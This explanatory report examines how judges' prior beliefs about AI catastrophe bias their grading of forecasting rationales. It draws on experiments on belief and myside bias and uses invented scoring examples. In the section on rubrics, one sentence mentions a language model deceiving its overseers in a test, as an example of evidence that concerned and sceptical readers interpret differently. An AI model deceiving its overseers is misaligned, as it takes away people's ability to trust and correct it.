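# Belief bias when judges rate arguments about AI catastrophe

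## Why reasoning about AI catastrophe is graded by judges, and how a judge's beliefs can enter the grade

A forecast of AI catastrophe gives the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by some date, often 2100. This report calls people who give a substantial probability the concerned camp, and people who give a very low one the sceptical camp. Forecasters usually also write a rationale, which explains the reasoning behind their probability. Nobody can yet check these probabilities against events, so organisers of tournaments and prizes have sometimes asked judges to grade the rationales instead. A judge, or rater, is the person or language model that scores a rationale's quality. But most people qualified to judge reasoning about AI catastrophe already have an opinion about whether one is likely, which can influence their grades.

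### Why nobody can score the forecast itself

Forecasts on ordinary questions are easy to score. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, someone who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.09, and someone who gave it 2% scores 0.0004. A forecast about 2100 can't be scored this way until 2100, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be alive to score it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that by the time rigorous answers arrive, policymakers may have waited too long to act.

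Waiting to see what happens would not help much either. An event given a well-judged 10% chance still happens one time in ten, which makes the forecast look wrong. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, deal with this noise by averaging each forecaster's results over many questions. Whether AI causes a catastrophe this century is a single question, so there are no other outcomes to average it with.

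Accuracy on questions that resolve soon has not shown whose forecasts about AI catastrophe to trust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts in relevant fields and others superforecasters, who are generalists with top records on short-range questions. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. That gives no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100. Even if one group had clearly done better, it would remain unclear whether skill at forecasting three years ahead carries over to eighty.

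The main alternative to grading is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict other forecasters' forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Organisers split accurate forecasters at random into teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer. Feedback arrives within days, however distant the date in the question. In one of the researchers' studies, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. But two teams can converge on a shared misconception, as the 2022 report concedes. The method also scores only a number, not the reasons behind it. Teams could instead predict each other's ratings of explanations, but people would then still have to grade reasoning.

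There are good grounds for wanting the reasons in. A forecaster can be right with a bad theory, or wrong with a good one, and policymakers do not get far with a bare "42%". The 2022 report therefore proposes to credit a rationale with the improvement it brings about in its readers' forecasts. Take a reader at probability p who shifts by Δ after reading, on a question whose outcome y is 1 or 0. The rationale earns

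(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

averaged over all readers. If a reader moves from 10% to 20% and the event then happens, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.64 and the rationale earns 0.17. If the event does not happen, the rationale loses 0.03. It is a neat measure, and for a question about 2100 nobody can compute it, because y is missing. All an organiser can observe is Δ, how far readers moved, and a bad argument can move readers too. The 2022 tournament paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' views accurately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers are testing these as early indicators of reliability at long range, so the answer is itself some decades off.

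The remaining option is to have someone read the reasoning and judge how good it is. This only makes sense if good reasoning and true conclusions tend to go together, and on problems with known answers they do to some extent. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 arguments that teams had written for puzzles in areas such as logic, probability and geolocation. They showed raters two arguments at a time and asked which was better justified, without revealing which answer was more accurate. Novices picked the argument for the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time and people with expertise in judging reasoning did so 74.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But most of the puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, and few raters can have had a prior position to defend on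 a syllogism.

### What a rubric asks for

A rubric lists what a judge should reward. Rubrics for forecasting rationales differ in wording but mostly list the same four criteria: relevant evidence, base rates (how often comparable events have happened), serious treatment of counter-arguments, and a probability that follows from the reasons. Many raters have used a rubric called CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym from the training that the winning team gave its forecasters in a geopolitical tournament run from 2011 to 2015. Its criteria include comparison classes, statistical models, other perspectives and low-probability "wildcards". Raters scored each rationale from 1 ("Not at all useful") to 5 ("Extremely Useful").

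Karvetski and colleagues compared 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales, with what later happened. For single forecasts, the average rating correlated with accuracy at only .07. For averages over a forecaster's whole season, the correlation was .40. Raters also tended to rate longer rationales higher. The square root of the word count correlated at .62 with the ratings, but hardly at all with the accuracy of single forecasts. The raters agreed little with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of .24, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

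These raters did not see the probability attached to a rationale, which is a partial form of blinding (hiding the author, the stated probability or the conclusion from the judge). But they had already forecast the same questions, so each had a view before rating. With agreement this low, those views could have had a large effect on the ratings, but the low agreement does not show that they did. Raters may just have valued different qualities in a rationale.

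Some rubric items leave a judge far less discretion than others. Whether a rationale contains a base rate is close to a matter of fact, but judges can disagree about whether it is the right one. A sceptical judge may think the natural comparison class for advanced AI is earlier technologies, none of which wiped anybody out, while a concerned judge may think it is the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the less capable ones. Choosing between these classes is largely a judgement about AI risk itself. Similarly, anyone can check that a cited experiment exists, but if a language model deceived its overseers in a test, one reader will see an early warning and another a laboratory artefact. A judge can also count the counter-arguments a writer discusses, but must still decide whether the best one is among them.

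The requirement that the probability follow from the reasons seems the most formal item on the list, and it is useful on ordinary questions. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model look for sixty features in each rationale, and the fit between forecast and rationale had the largest positive weight in their models for predicting accuracy. The requirement is harder to apply to AI catastrophe. If a rationale sets out five ways in which humans could lose control of an AI system and ends at 3%, whether 3% follows depends on how likely each of the five is, which is what the camps disagree about. Judgments of two other features on the same list, "Extreme Confidence" and "Simplification Bias", also depend strongly on the judge's beliefs. A forecast of 0.1% can look overconfident to a concerned judge and sober to a sceptical one, and nobody can call an account oversimplified without some idea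 of how complicated the truth is.

### The ways a belief gets into the score

A judge's prior is what the judge believed about the conclusion before reading the rationale, stated as a probability where possible, such as 20% or 0.5% for AI catastrophe by 2100. Every informed judge has a prior, and having one is not improper. An ideological prior comes from belonging to a camp, community or political side, along with other views held there. Someone who joins a group of AI-safety enthusiasts and adopts its estimate of doom together with its vocabulary and its position on regulation has an ideological prior. So does an engineer whose colleagues all treat talk of doom as marketing.

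The two are hard to tell apart from outside. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent cause. These figures come from a passage of the tournament's report that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. The groups differed in their social ties as well as their estimates, but people may join a community because they are already worried, and we can't tell from the percentages which came first. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which is about equally consistent with a shared outlook and a generally gloomy temperament.

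Belief bias means judging an argument's logic or strength by how believable its conclusion is. Suppose someone argues that any system that can design its own successors will escape human control, that advanced AI will be able to design its own successors, and that advanced AI will therefore escape human control. The conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not one accepts them. A sceptical judge who marks the *logic* down because the conclusion sounds absurd shows belief bias.

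Myside bias is broader than belief bias. It means producing or evaluating arguments in a way that favours the position one already holds, and the abstract of *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* also applies it to how people generate evidence and test hypotheses. A judge worried about AI catastrophe shows myside bias by calling a survey of AI researchers solid when a high-risk rationale cites it, but criticising its response rate when a low-risk rationale does.

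Belief bias and myside bias often occur together, but belief bias can in principle occur without myside bias. A judge with no side in the dispute may still find human extinction hard to picture and mark down every argument for it. According to Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, work on belief bias uses deductive inferences, while most experiments on myside bias use informal arguments of the sort people have in real life. They add that neutral readers tend not to show myside bias and that firm believers show more of it than mild ones. This is a problem for a field that recruits its judges from people who have thought about AI risk for years, because they may hold firm beliefs about it.

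Neither bias is directly visible in a set of scores. An organiser can hope to measure the agreement effect, which is the extra score a rationale gets from a judge who already accepts its conclusion, with its quality held fixed. The organiser must also separate this effect from severity, a judge's tendency to score every rationale low or high, whatever it concludes. For example, if a professor who has never given anyone more than 6 out of 10 gives a high-risk rationale 5, the organiser can't take that as a sign of scepticism about AI risk without seeing how she scores low-risk rationales.

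### Four invented scores

The following table is invented. One rationale argues that the risk of AI catastrophe is high, the other argues that it is low, and a group of judges from each camp scores both out of 10.

| Invented average scores | High-risk rationale | Low-risk rationale | High-risk minus low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned judges | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Sceptical judges | 5 | 7 | −2 |

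The winner would depend on which judges the organiser had hired, because a panel of only concerned judges would rate the high-risk rationale twice as good as the other, while a panel of only sceptics would prefer the other rationale.

The last column shows that each camp prefers the rationale it agrees with, which suggests that judges are rewarding agreement. If both camps had preferred the high-risk rationale by about the same margin, that would have suggested it was better, since sceptics have no partisan reason to prefer it. The rationales may still differ in quality, because concerned judges favour their own side's rationale by 4 points and sceptics favour theirs by only 2.

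If both camps are equally biased, we can calculate how much of the difference in scores comes from quality and how much from agreement. Let Q be how much better the high-risk rationale really is, and let A be the effect of agreeing with a rationale's conclusion. Concerned judges agree with the high-risk rationale, so Q + A = 4. Sceptics agree with the low-risk one, so Q − A = −2. Adding the equations gives 2Q = 2, so Q is 1 point and A is 3. We can check this by subtracting 3 points from each score that a judge gave to a conclusion they agreed with. The 8 becomes 5 and the 7 becomes 4, so both camps now give the high-risk rationale 5 and the low-risk one 4.

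How harshly each camp grades overall does not affect this calculation. If the sceptics gave 3 and 5 instead of 5 and 7, their gap would still be −2 and the answers would not change. The answers do depend on the assumption that both camps are equally biased. If only the concerned judges were biased, the same four scores would mean that the high-risk rationale was 2 points worse; if only the sceptics were biased, it would be 4 points better. The table cannot show which of these cases is true. "Quality" here also means only whatever both camps reward apart from agreement, which could include length, judging by the geopolitical raters.

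An agreement effect of 3 points does not by itself show that anyone judged badly, and opinions differ on how to interpret it. One view is that ratings of reasoning about AI catastrophe mostly reflect agreement, so a high score is better evidence about the judge than about the rationale. Another is that judges can legitimately use their priors, because what they already know about a conclusion bears on how much an argument for it should count. Baccini and Hartmann offer a justification for this second view from probability theory, which holds under certain conditions.

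## The case that quality ratings mostly record agreement

The evidence that people rate arguments by whether they agree with them comes mostly from experiments on ordinary readers. Psychologists began with logic puzzles. These differ greatly from rationales about AI, but each puzzle has a right answer, so a researcher can tell when a belief has caused a reader's mistake.

### Puzzles with believable and unbelievable answers

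Evans, Barston and Pollard published the best-known of these experiments in 1983, in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave people syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Some syllogisms were valid, meaning that the conclusion had to be true if the premises were, and others were invalid. Both kinds included some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones.

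In a similar puzzle, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. That second conclusion is still true, since heroin is addictive. A reader who goes by believability will misjudge the validity of both conclusions.

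Averaged over three experiments, people accepted the conclusions at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People did pay attention to the logic, since validity raised acceptance by an average of 32 percentage points. But believability raised it by 47 points, and people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

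Validity also made a larger difference when the conclusion was unbelievable (46 points) than when it was believable (18 points), a pattern statisticians call an interaction. A natural explanation is that people accept believable conclusions and check the logic only when the conclusion looks wrong. A concerned judge who worked this way would look for flaws in the low-risk rationales and accept the high-risk ones, whether good or bad. The judge's scores for high-risk rationales would then reflect very little of their quality.

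### A worse eye or a lower bar

That explanation rests on subtracting one percentage from another, which can be misleading. Many researchers now prefer signal detection analysis, which comes from the study of perception, such as whether a listener can detect a faint tone. Applied to arguments, it assumes that readers form an impression of how strong each argument is and accept those above some threshold. Beliefs could make sound and unsound arguments harder to tell apart, or they could shift the threshold.

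The analysis gives each possibility its own number:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

C = −[Z(H) + Z(F)] / 2

H is the share of sound arguments the reader accepts, and F is the share of unsound ones the reader accepts. Z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. A higher C means the reader is less willing to accept arguments of either kind.

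Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, illustrate the difference with two invented readers. One accepts 80% of the sound arguments and 40% of the unsound ones, and the other accepts 60% and 20%. They are equally good at telling the arguments apart, with a d′ of 1.09 each, but C is −0.29 for the first reader and 0.29 for the second, who sets a higher bar. A severe judge sets a high bar for every argument, while a judge influenced by agreement sets a lower bar for one side's arguments than for the other's.

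Putting the 1983 acceptance rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, which still looks like a loss of discernment. However, the formula assumes that valid arguments vary in apparent strength exactly as much as invalid ones do. If valid arguments vary about 1.7 times as much, a reader who discerns validity equally well in both cases, but accepts believable conclusions more readily, would produce all four rates in the table. The four rates alone are therefore not enough to determine whether believable conclusions reduce discernment or only lower the standard for acceptance.

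In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people how confident they were in each answer, which indicates what they would have accepted under a stricter or looser standard. They concluded that believability changes how readily people accept an argument but not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. This is still disputed, and Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) describe a rival account in which a believable conclusion makes the argument itself seem stronger while the reader is working through it. An organiser could not tell from a judge's scores which of these had happened, since a lenient judge and a judge who finds the argument stronger would both give a higher score.

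The puzzles about cigarettes also differ from the AI debate because nearly everyone agrees about cigarettes, so belief pushes readers in the same direction, whereas AI catastrophe divides them. *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) used conclusions that divide people too. In its first study, 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 syllogisms. Half had conclusions that suited liberals, such as "Abortion is not murder", and half had conclusions that suited conservatives, such as "Tax increases harm the economy". Participants were told to assume the premises were true and to judge only whether the conclusion followed.

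Participants got 73% of the syllogisms right. The more conservative they were, the more readily they accepted conservative conclusions and the less readily they accepted liberal ones, whether or not the argument was sound. As a result, liberals and conservatives were each better at finding the flaws in the other side's arguments. The researchers found the same bias in two further studies, one with syllogisms in more conversational language and one with a nationally representative American sample.

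Soundness still mattered a great deal. In the first study, the odds that a participant accepted an argument were 8.59 times higher if it was sound. The odds ratio for the match between the participant's politics and the argument's was 1.49. The two figures are not directly comparable, because soundness is yes-or-no and politics was measured on a seven-point scale. But participants were clearly doing more than accepting arguments that matched their politics. Any evidence that ratings mostly record agreement has to come from arguments that logic alone can't settle.

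In their own experiments, Wolfe and Kurby gave American students one-sentence arguments of this kind about whether spanking works and whether television violence causes real violence. Each argument had a claim and a reason, and students had to say whether the reason supported the claim. In the flawed arguments, it did not. For example, one flawed argument was that television violence is harmless because violent programmes have mostly male characters.

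Wolfe and Kurby ran the experiment three times, with 40, 118 and 173 students. Each time, students were more willing to accept reasons for claims they believed, but belief did not affect how well they told good reasons from irrelevant ones. The second experiment included students with no firm view on the topics, and they were no better at telling the two apart. Finding no difference among only 40 students would mean little, but the result is harder to dismiss with 173.

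If the same holds for rationales about AI, belief bias does less damage than the selective checking of logic puzzles would imply. A concerned judge and a sceptic could both rank ten high-risk rationales sensibly, and in much the same order. But each judge would hold high-risk and low-risk rationales to different standards, so the bias would distort comparisons between the two, which is what most people want a contest to compare.

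### How an unwelcome argument comes to look weak

Saying that readers set a lower bar for arguments they agree with describes the pattern in the scores but doesn't explain the readers' thinking. Most explanations start from an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, which Edwards and Smith (1996) describe in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. Lord and his colleagues recruited people who believed that the death penalty deters murder and people who believed that it does not. Everyone read about two studies, one supporting each view, along with criticisms of each study and replies to the criticisms. Each group found the study supporting its own view more convincing, and the two groups ended up further apart than they had started.

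The growing disagreement is the best-known result, but Edwards and Smith point out that it follows from the ratings. If each group gives more weight to the study it likes, mixed evidence will increase their disagreement. They also fault the experiment for covering only one topic and for giving readers a set of criticisms, which may have prompted them to look for flaws they would not have looked for on their own.

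Their own explanation has four steps. Suppose a sceptical judge reads the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

1. Reading the argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the judge's existing view that AI catastrophe is very unlikely.
2. The argument clashes with that view, so the judge deliberately searches memory for something to undermine it.
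3. The search takes in beliefs and arguments against the premises as well as the conclusion. The judge may recall that many capable people show no interest in power, or that earlier predictions about AI went wrong.
4. The judge combines whatever turned up with any other thoughts about the argument, and scores it.

When a judge welcomes an argument's conclusion, they don't look for objections, so they find fewer reasons to lower the score. Their objections to an unwelcome argument may all be valid, but the ratings are still biased because they looked for objections on only one side, which the judge is unlikely to notice.

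This account predicts that people will take longer over unwelcome arguments and have more thoughts about them, mostly rebuttals. A simpler theory, that people just know more arguments for their own side, predicts that they will have about as many thoughts whichever side an argument takes.

To test this, Edwards and Smith had 54 University of Michigan students rate 14 arguments, one on each side of seven issues. They had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. For example, one argued that the death penalty should be abolished because courts may sentence innocent people to death. The researchers told students to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and stressed that this was different from agreeing with it.

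On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and spent significantly longer reading the unwelcome ones. When they later wrote down their thoughts on these issues, those given an unwelcome conclusion wrote more rebuttals than those given a welcome one. Among students with moderate opinions, ratings also rose with agreement for all 14 arguments, though most of these correlations were too weak to be statistically significant on their own.

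Belief made no significant difference on the remaining two issues, the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. The students said they knew less about these than about most of the others, and Edwards and Smith suggest that the students had less motive to defend their opinions.

A second experiment looked at the role of emotion. All 85 students had scored near the average on a test of facts about the death penalty, so differences in knowledge could not explain much. Everyone read a single argument for abolition. Students who disagreed with it wrote an average of 5.21 thoughts, compared with 3.45 for students who agreed. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings rated the argument lower and wrote more rebuttals than students with weak feelings, but they also tended to repeat the same points in different words. A judge's long list of objections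 to a rationale may therefore contain only two or three distinct objections.

The reading times are good evidence that people work harder on arguments they dislike. The evidence that they spend this time searching for rebuttals is less direct, because students listed their thoughts only after giving their ratings. The effect of extra thinking also seems to vary. *Reasoning about climate change* reports a later test that compared quick, intuitive judgements with considered ones. It found no evidence specifically favouring the theory that people use deliberation to defend their own side, and deliberation had no significant effect on arguments in favour of climate science. The researchers suspect that most participants had heard those arguments before and had already formed opinions of them. The same may be true of people who have followed the AI debate for years.

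### Weighing belief against quality

Showing that ratings *mostly* record agreement requires comparing the effect of belief with the effect of quality. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) did this in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. They ran three experiments using arguments like those people see on social media, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and cancel culture. Participants first rated how true or false they found a claim on a seven-point scale, then rated one argument about it from 1 (extremely bad) to 6 (extremely good).

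The first two experiments used good and bad arguments. The good ones summarised evidence from an educational website that sets out both sides of political questions. The bad ones relied on fallacies, such as circular reasoning or the claim that a view was right because a prominent person or many people held it. Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, and arguments they agreed with above those they did not, but belief had the larger effect. A follow-up paper by the researchers and two colleagues put it at about 2.5 times the effect of quality. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news report on the published version, gives a ratio of roughly three.

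In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the order made no difference. This was a check on whether the procedure had invited the result, since someone who has just said that abortion should be legal may feel bound to praise an argument for it, or may guess that the researchers want beliefs to count.

The follow-up paper, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, gives fuller figures. In its experiment, 152 Americans rated good arguments, appeals to authority and inconsistent arguments, each 75 words long. An inconsistent argument gave evidence for its conclusion, then good evidence against it, then more evidence for it, and ended by drawing the conclusion without addressing the evidence against it. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) repeated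 the comparison between good and inconsistent arguments with 112 Americans in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. The table gives the effects in points on the six-point quality scale.

| | Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2024 | Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From strongest disbelief to strongest belief | 1.95 | 1.2 |
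| From inconsistent to good argument | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| From appeal to authority to good argument | 1.45 | not part of the study |

Belief has the largest effect in both studies, but how far it exceeds the effect of quality depends on how bad the researchers make the bad arguments. The effect of belief is only about a third larger than that of quality when the bad arguments are appeals to authority, but 1.8 to 2.5 times as large when they are inconsistent. If the researchers had used gibberish, quality would probably have had a much larger effect than belief.

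The figure for belief is also the largest the scale allows, because it compares people who find a claim extremely false with people who find it extremely true. In the 2024 study, each step on the seven-point belief scale corresponded to about a third of a point in the quality rating. Two raters had to be about two and a half steps apart in that study, and more than three in the 2025 study, before their disagreement mattered more than the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. So when two people disagree only mildly, the quality of the argument matters more than their beliefs.

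This suggests that the claim about agreement is strongest when a panel includes people from far ends of the dispute, such as firmly concerned and firmly sceptical judges. The claim may also be stronger for forecasting contests than for the experiments, which compared decent arguments with fallacies. Someone who enters a contest is unlikely to argue in a circle or rest the whole case on a celebrity's opinion, so serious rationales probably differ less in quality than the arguments tested. If the effect of belief stays the same while the differences in quality shrink, belief will explain more of the differences in scores.

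### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

All of these comparisons rely on the researchers' view of which arguments were good. Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment allowed a check that doesn't depend on that view. According to Hedrih's report, each topic had a left-leaning and a right-leaning inconsistent argument, built from essentially the same sentences in a different order and ending in opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

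This comes close to measuring an agreement effect directly, because the text hardly changes between versions. In the invented scores, each camp preferred the version it agreed with. A difference in quality would not explain that split, though one version might have been slightly better, since the same sentences can support one conclusion more than its opposite.

The texts were unusual, though, in giving equally good evidence for and against their conclusions. This leaves readers to decide which half counts, and their own beliefs are an easy way to decide. A carefully argued rationale leaves less room for this. But many writers on AI catastrophe set out considerations on both sides before settling on a probability, and two forecasters can work through much the same list and end at 1% and 20% because they weigh the items differently.

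Similar results have come from Britain. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments on immigration with 840 adults in total. People who favoured immigrants rated the arguments for immigrants as stronger, and people who opposed them did the reverse. Deans-Browne also worked on the American studies, so this is not a fully independent check on their finding.

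### Does agreement add the same amount to every argument?

In both the 2024 and the 2025 studies, the gap between ratings of good and bad arguments stayed about the same whatever the rater believed. Agreement seemed to raise the ratings of good and bad arguments by the same amount, as in the invented example where A added 3 points to either rationale. This fits Wolfe and Kurby's finding that belief shifts people's threshold for accepting an argument but doesn't affect how well they tell good arguments from bad ones.

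In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) split the six-point ratings into two groups, in effect counting each argument as accepted or rejected, and applied signal detection analysis. In this earlier analysis, belief did affect discernment. The stronger the participants' beliefs about the arguments, the better they told good ones from bad ones. This surprised the researchers, because work on syllogisms had suggested that people are worse at spotting bad logic when they believe the conclusion. The effect was absent when they analysed the original ratings with an ordinary linear model.

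The two methods may disagree because they make different assumptions about how belief relates to ratings. A one-point difference between two averages can mean a large or small difference in how many people accept each argument, depending on where it falls on the scale. Contest organisers therefore can't be sure whether strong believers are less discerning than other judges, equally discerning or slightly more so. There is much stronger evidence that belief raises the scores judges give their own side, since this effect appeared with both methods.

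We also don't know why people who agree with an argument give it higher scores. Edwards and Smith's theory concerns what people do with arguments they dislike. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested the complementary idea that an argument people like reminds them of other things they know in its favour, and that they then give the argument credit for these too. If so, readers should later have trouble remembering which supporting points were in the text. They should correctly recognise more of the welcome statements they had read, but also wrongly recognise more of those they had not.

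The researchers gave participants a surprise memory test to check whether misremembering explained their ratings. For good arguments, belief had no consistent effect on memory. For inconsistent arguments, people were more confident that they had seen statements they agreed with, but only by 0.24 points on a six-point scale. That difference is too small to explain the 1.2-point effect on ratings, so a judge who overrates a rationale they agree with has probably not misremembered it.

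### A taste for one-sided arguments

Some preferences that look like myside bias don't depend on which side the rater takes. Baron (1995), in *Myside bias in thinking about abortion*, asked college students to grade notes that hypothetical classmates had made for a class discussion of abortion. When the notes were one-sided, students gave higher grades to classmates they agreed with. But most students also graded one-sided notes higher than notes that covered both sides, even when the classmate was on the opposite side from them.

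Many students seem to have thought that a good case should make no concessions, like a barrister's. Those who preferred one-sided notes also tended to write them. Anyone reading their work would have suspected them of favouring their own position, and they wrote this way partly because they had a mistaken idea of good thinking.

Suppose concerned judges give 8 out of 10 to a high-risk rationale that never hesitates, and 4 to a low-risk rationale that spends half its length on how it could be wrong. The gap could come from agreement, or from a dislike of concessions that has nothing to do with AI. Sceptical judges' scores would help to show which. Sceptics who dislike concessions would also rate the low-risk rationale lower, despite agreeing with it, while sceptics who reward agreement would rate it higher.

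A preference for one-sided arguments would be a problem in itself. Judges who shared this preference with Baron's students would penalise forecasters for taking counter-arguments seriously, which rubrics for forecasting rationales require. Hiring equal numbers of concerned and sceptical judges would not help, since both groups could have the same preference.

### From abortion and gun control to AI

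The participants in these experiments were students, visitors to research websites and people recruited online. None of them were judging forecasts, and most rated arguments quickly and without a rubric. Whether expertise or better instructions would protect a judge from the effect of belief is a separate question, as is whether that effect is a mistake at all.

The arguments were also very short. Wolfe and Kurby's were each one sentence long, and the longest in Deans-Browne's American studies of 2024 and 2025 had 75 words, whereas a rationale about AI can go on for pages. It is unclear whether greater length would weaken or strengthen belief bias. A longer text gives judges more evidence to assess, so they may rely less on their beliefs. But it also contains more premises to attack, and Edwards and Smith's theory implies that a hostile reader would attack them.

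The experiment used familiar topics on which people had taken sides long before it began. For most of the public, AI catastrophe may be more like the two issues on which Edwards and Smith found no significant effect. But the people who usually judge rationales about AI risk may be as familiar with that dispute as American voters are with the one over abortion.

Another difference is that the political experiments used conclusions people could accept or reject, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", so it was easy to say who agreed. A rationale about AI ends in a probability. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen, yet may find that chance alarmingly high. They could feel closer to a rationale that ends at 20% than to one that ends at 0.1%, or could reject both as careless. Agreement depends on how far the rationale's probability is from the judge's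 own, and it is not obvious how to measure that distance. From 5%, 20% is further away in percentage points, but 0.1% is much further away as a ratio. We can't learn from the political experiments which kind of distance would affect a judge's score.

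## The case that a judge's prior belongs in the rating

The experiments on ordinary readers show that people give higher ratings to arguments they agree with, but not that they are wrong to do so. According to the Bayesian defence, a rational judge marks down an argument with a very improbable conclusion even without having found a mistake, because there is a good chance that it contains one. A sensible person likewise suspects a living-room thermometer that reads 60°C before finding anything wrong with it. The defence is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

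Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that even scientists rated research reports higher when the findings agreed with their beliefs. This need not be a failing, because a prior may sum up a great deal of evidence. A researcher who knows of forty experiments that found no effect has good reason to suspect a forty-first that finds a large one, and she would be ignoring that evidence if she judged the new experiment as though it were the first. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, credit Koehler with recognizing early that people with different priors *should* respond differently to the same information, even though this can look irrational from outside.

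### How far to mark a rationale down

An invented example shows how large a rational agreement effect could be. Suppose that every rationale concludes either that catastrophe will happen or that it won't, and that half of all rationales are sound, meaning that their premises are right and their reasoning is good. Sound rationales reach the true answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones reach it 50% of the time. (In strict logic a sound argument can't have a false conclusion, but forecasters work from incomplete evidence, so good reasoning sometimes leads to the wrong answer.)

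A concerned judge gives catastrophe a probability of 0.8 and picks up a rationale concluding that it will happen. Knowing only the conclusion, she can work out how likely the rationale is to be sound:

1. A sound rationale could reach this conclusion correctly, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or by bad luck when no catastrophe is coming, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The total is 0.74.
2. An unsound rationale reaches it with probability 0.5, whatever the truth.
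3. Half of all rationales are sound, so the probability that this one is sound is (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5), which is 0.60.

A sceptical judge who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.2 follows the same steps. The first total becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the answer is 0.13 / 0.38, or 0.34. For a low-risk rationale, the two judges' answers are reversed.

| Invented probability that the rationale is sound | High-risk rationale | Low-risk rationale |
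|---|---|---|
| Judge who gives catastrophe 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Judge who gives catastrophe 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

If the judges turned these probabilities into marks out of 10, each would give their own side's rationale 2.6 points more than the other side's. Two unbiased judges could therefore produce most of the 3-point advantage that agreement had in the earlier invented scores.

The size of the effect depends partly on how often sound rationales reach the truth. If they do so only 60% of the time, the concerned judge should think the high-risk rationale sound with probability 0.53, and the sceptic with probability 0.47. An improbable conclusion is evidence of unsound reasoning only to the extent that sound reasoning usually avoids false conclusions. Nobody knows how often sound reasoning gets the right answer about events in 2100, but it is presumably less often than about next year's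 elections. The defence is therefore weaker for harder questions, where a judge's prior should affect the rating less.

The example also assumes that the judges have read only the conclusion. Suppose both now check the rationale's sources and steps, and this check alone would make them 90% sure the rationale is sound. Once they also take the conclusion into account, the concerned judge is 93% sure and the sceptic 82%, provided the check works equally well on rationales of either kind. The gap between them has fallen from 26 percentage points to 11. The defence is therefore stronger for judges who skim, or who face claims they can't check, than for an expert who has spent an afternoon on the text.

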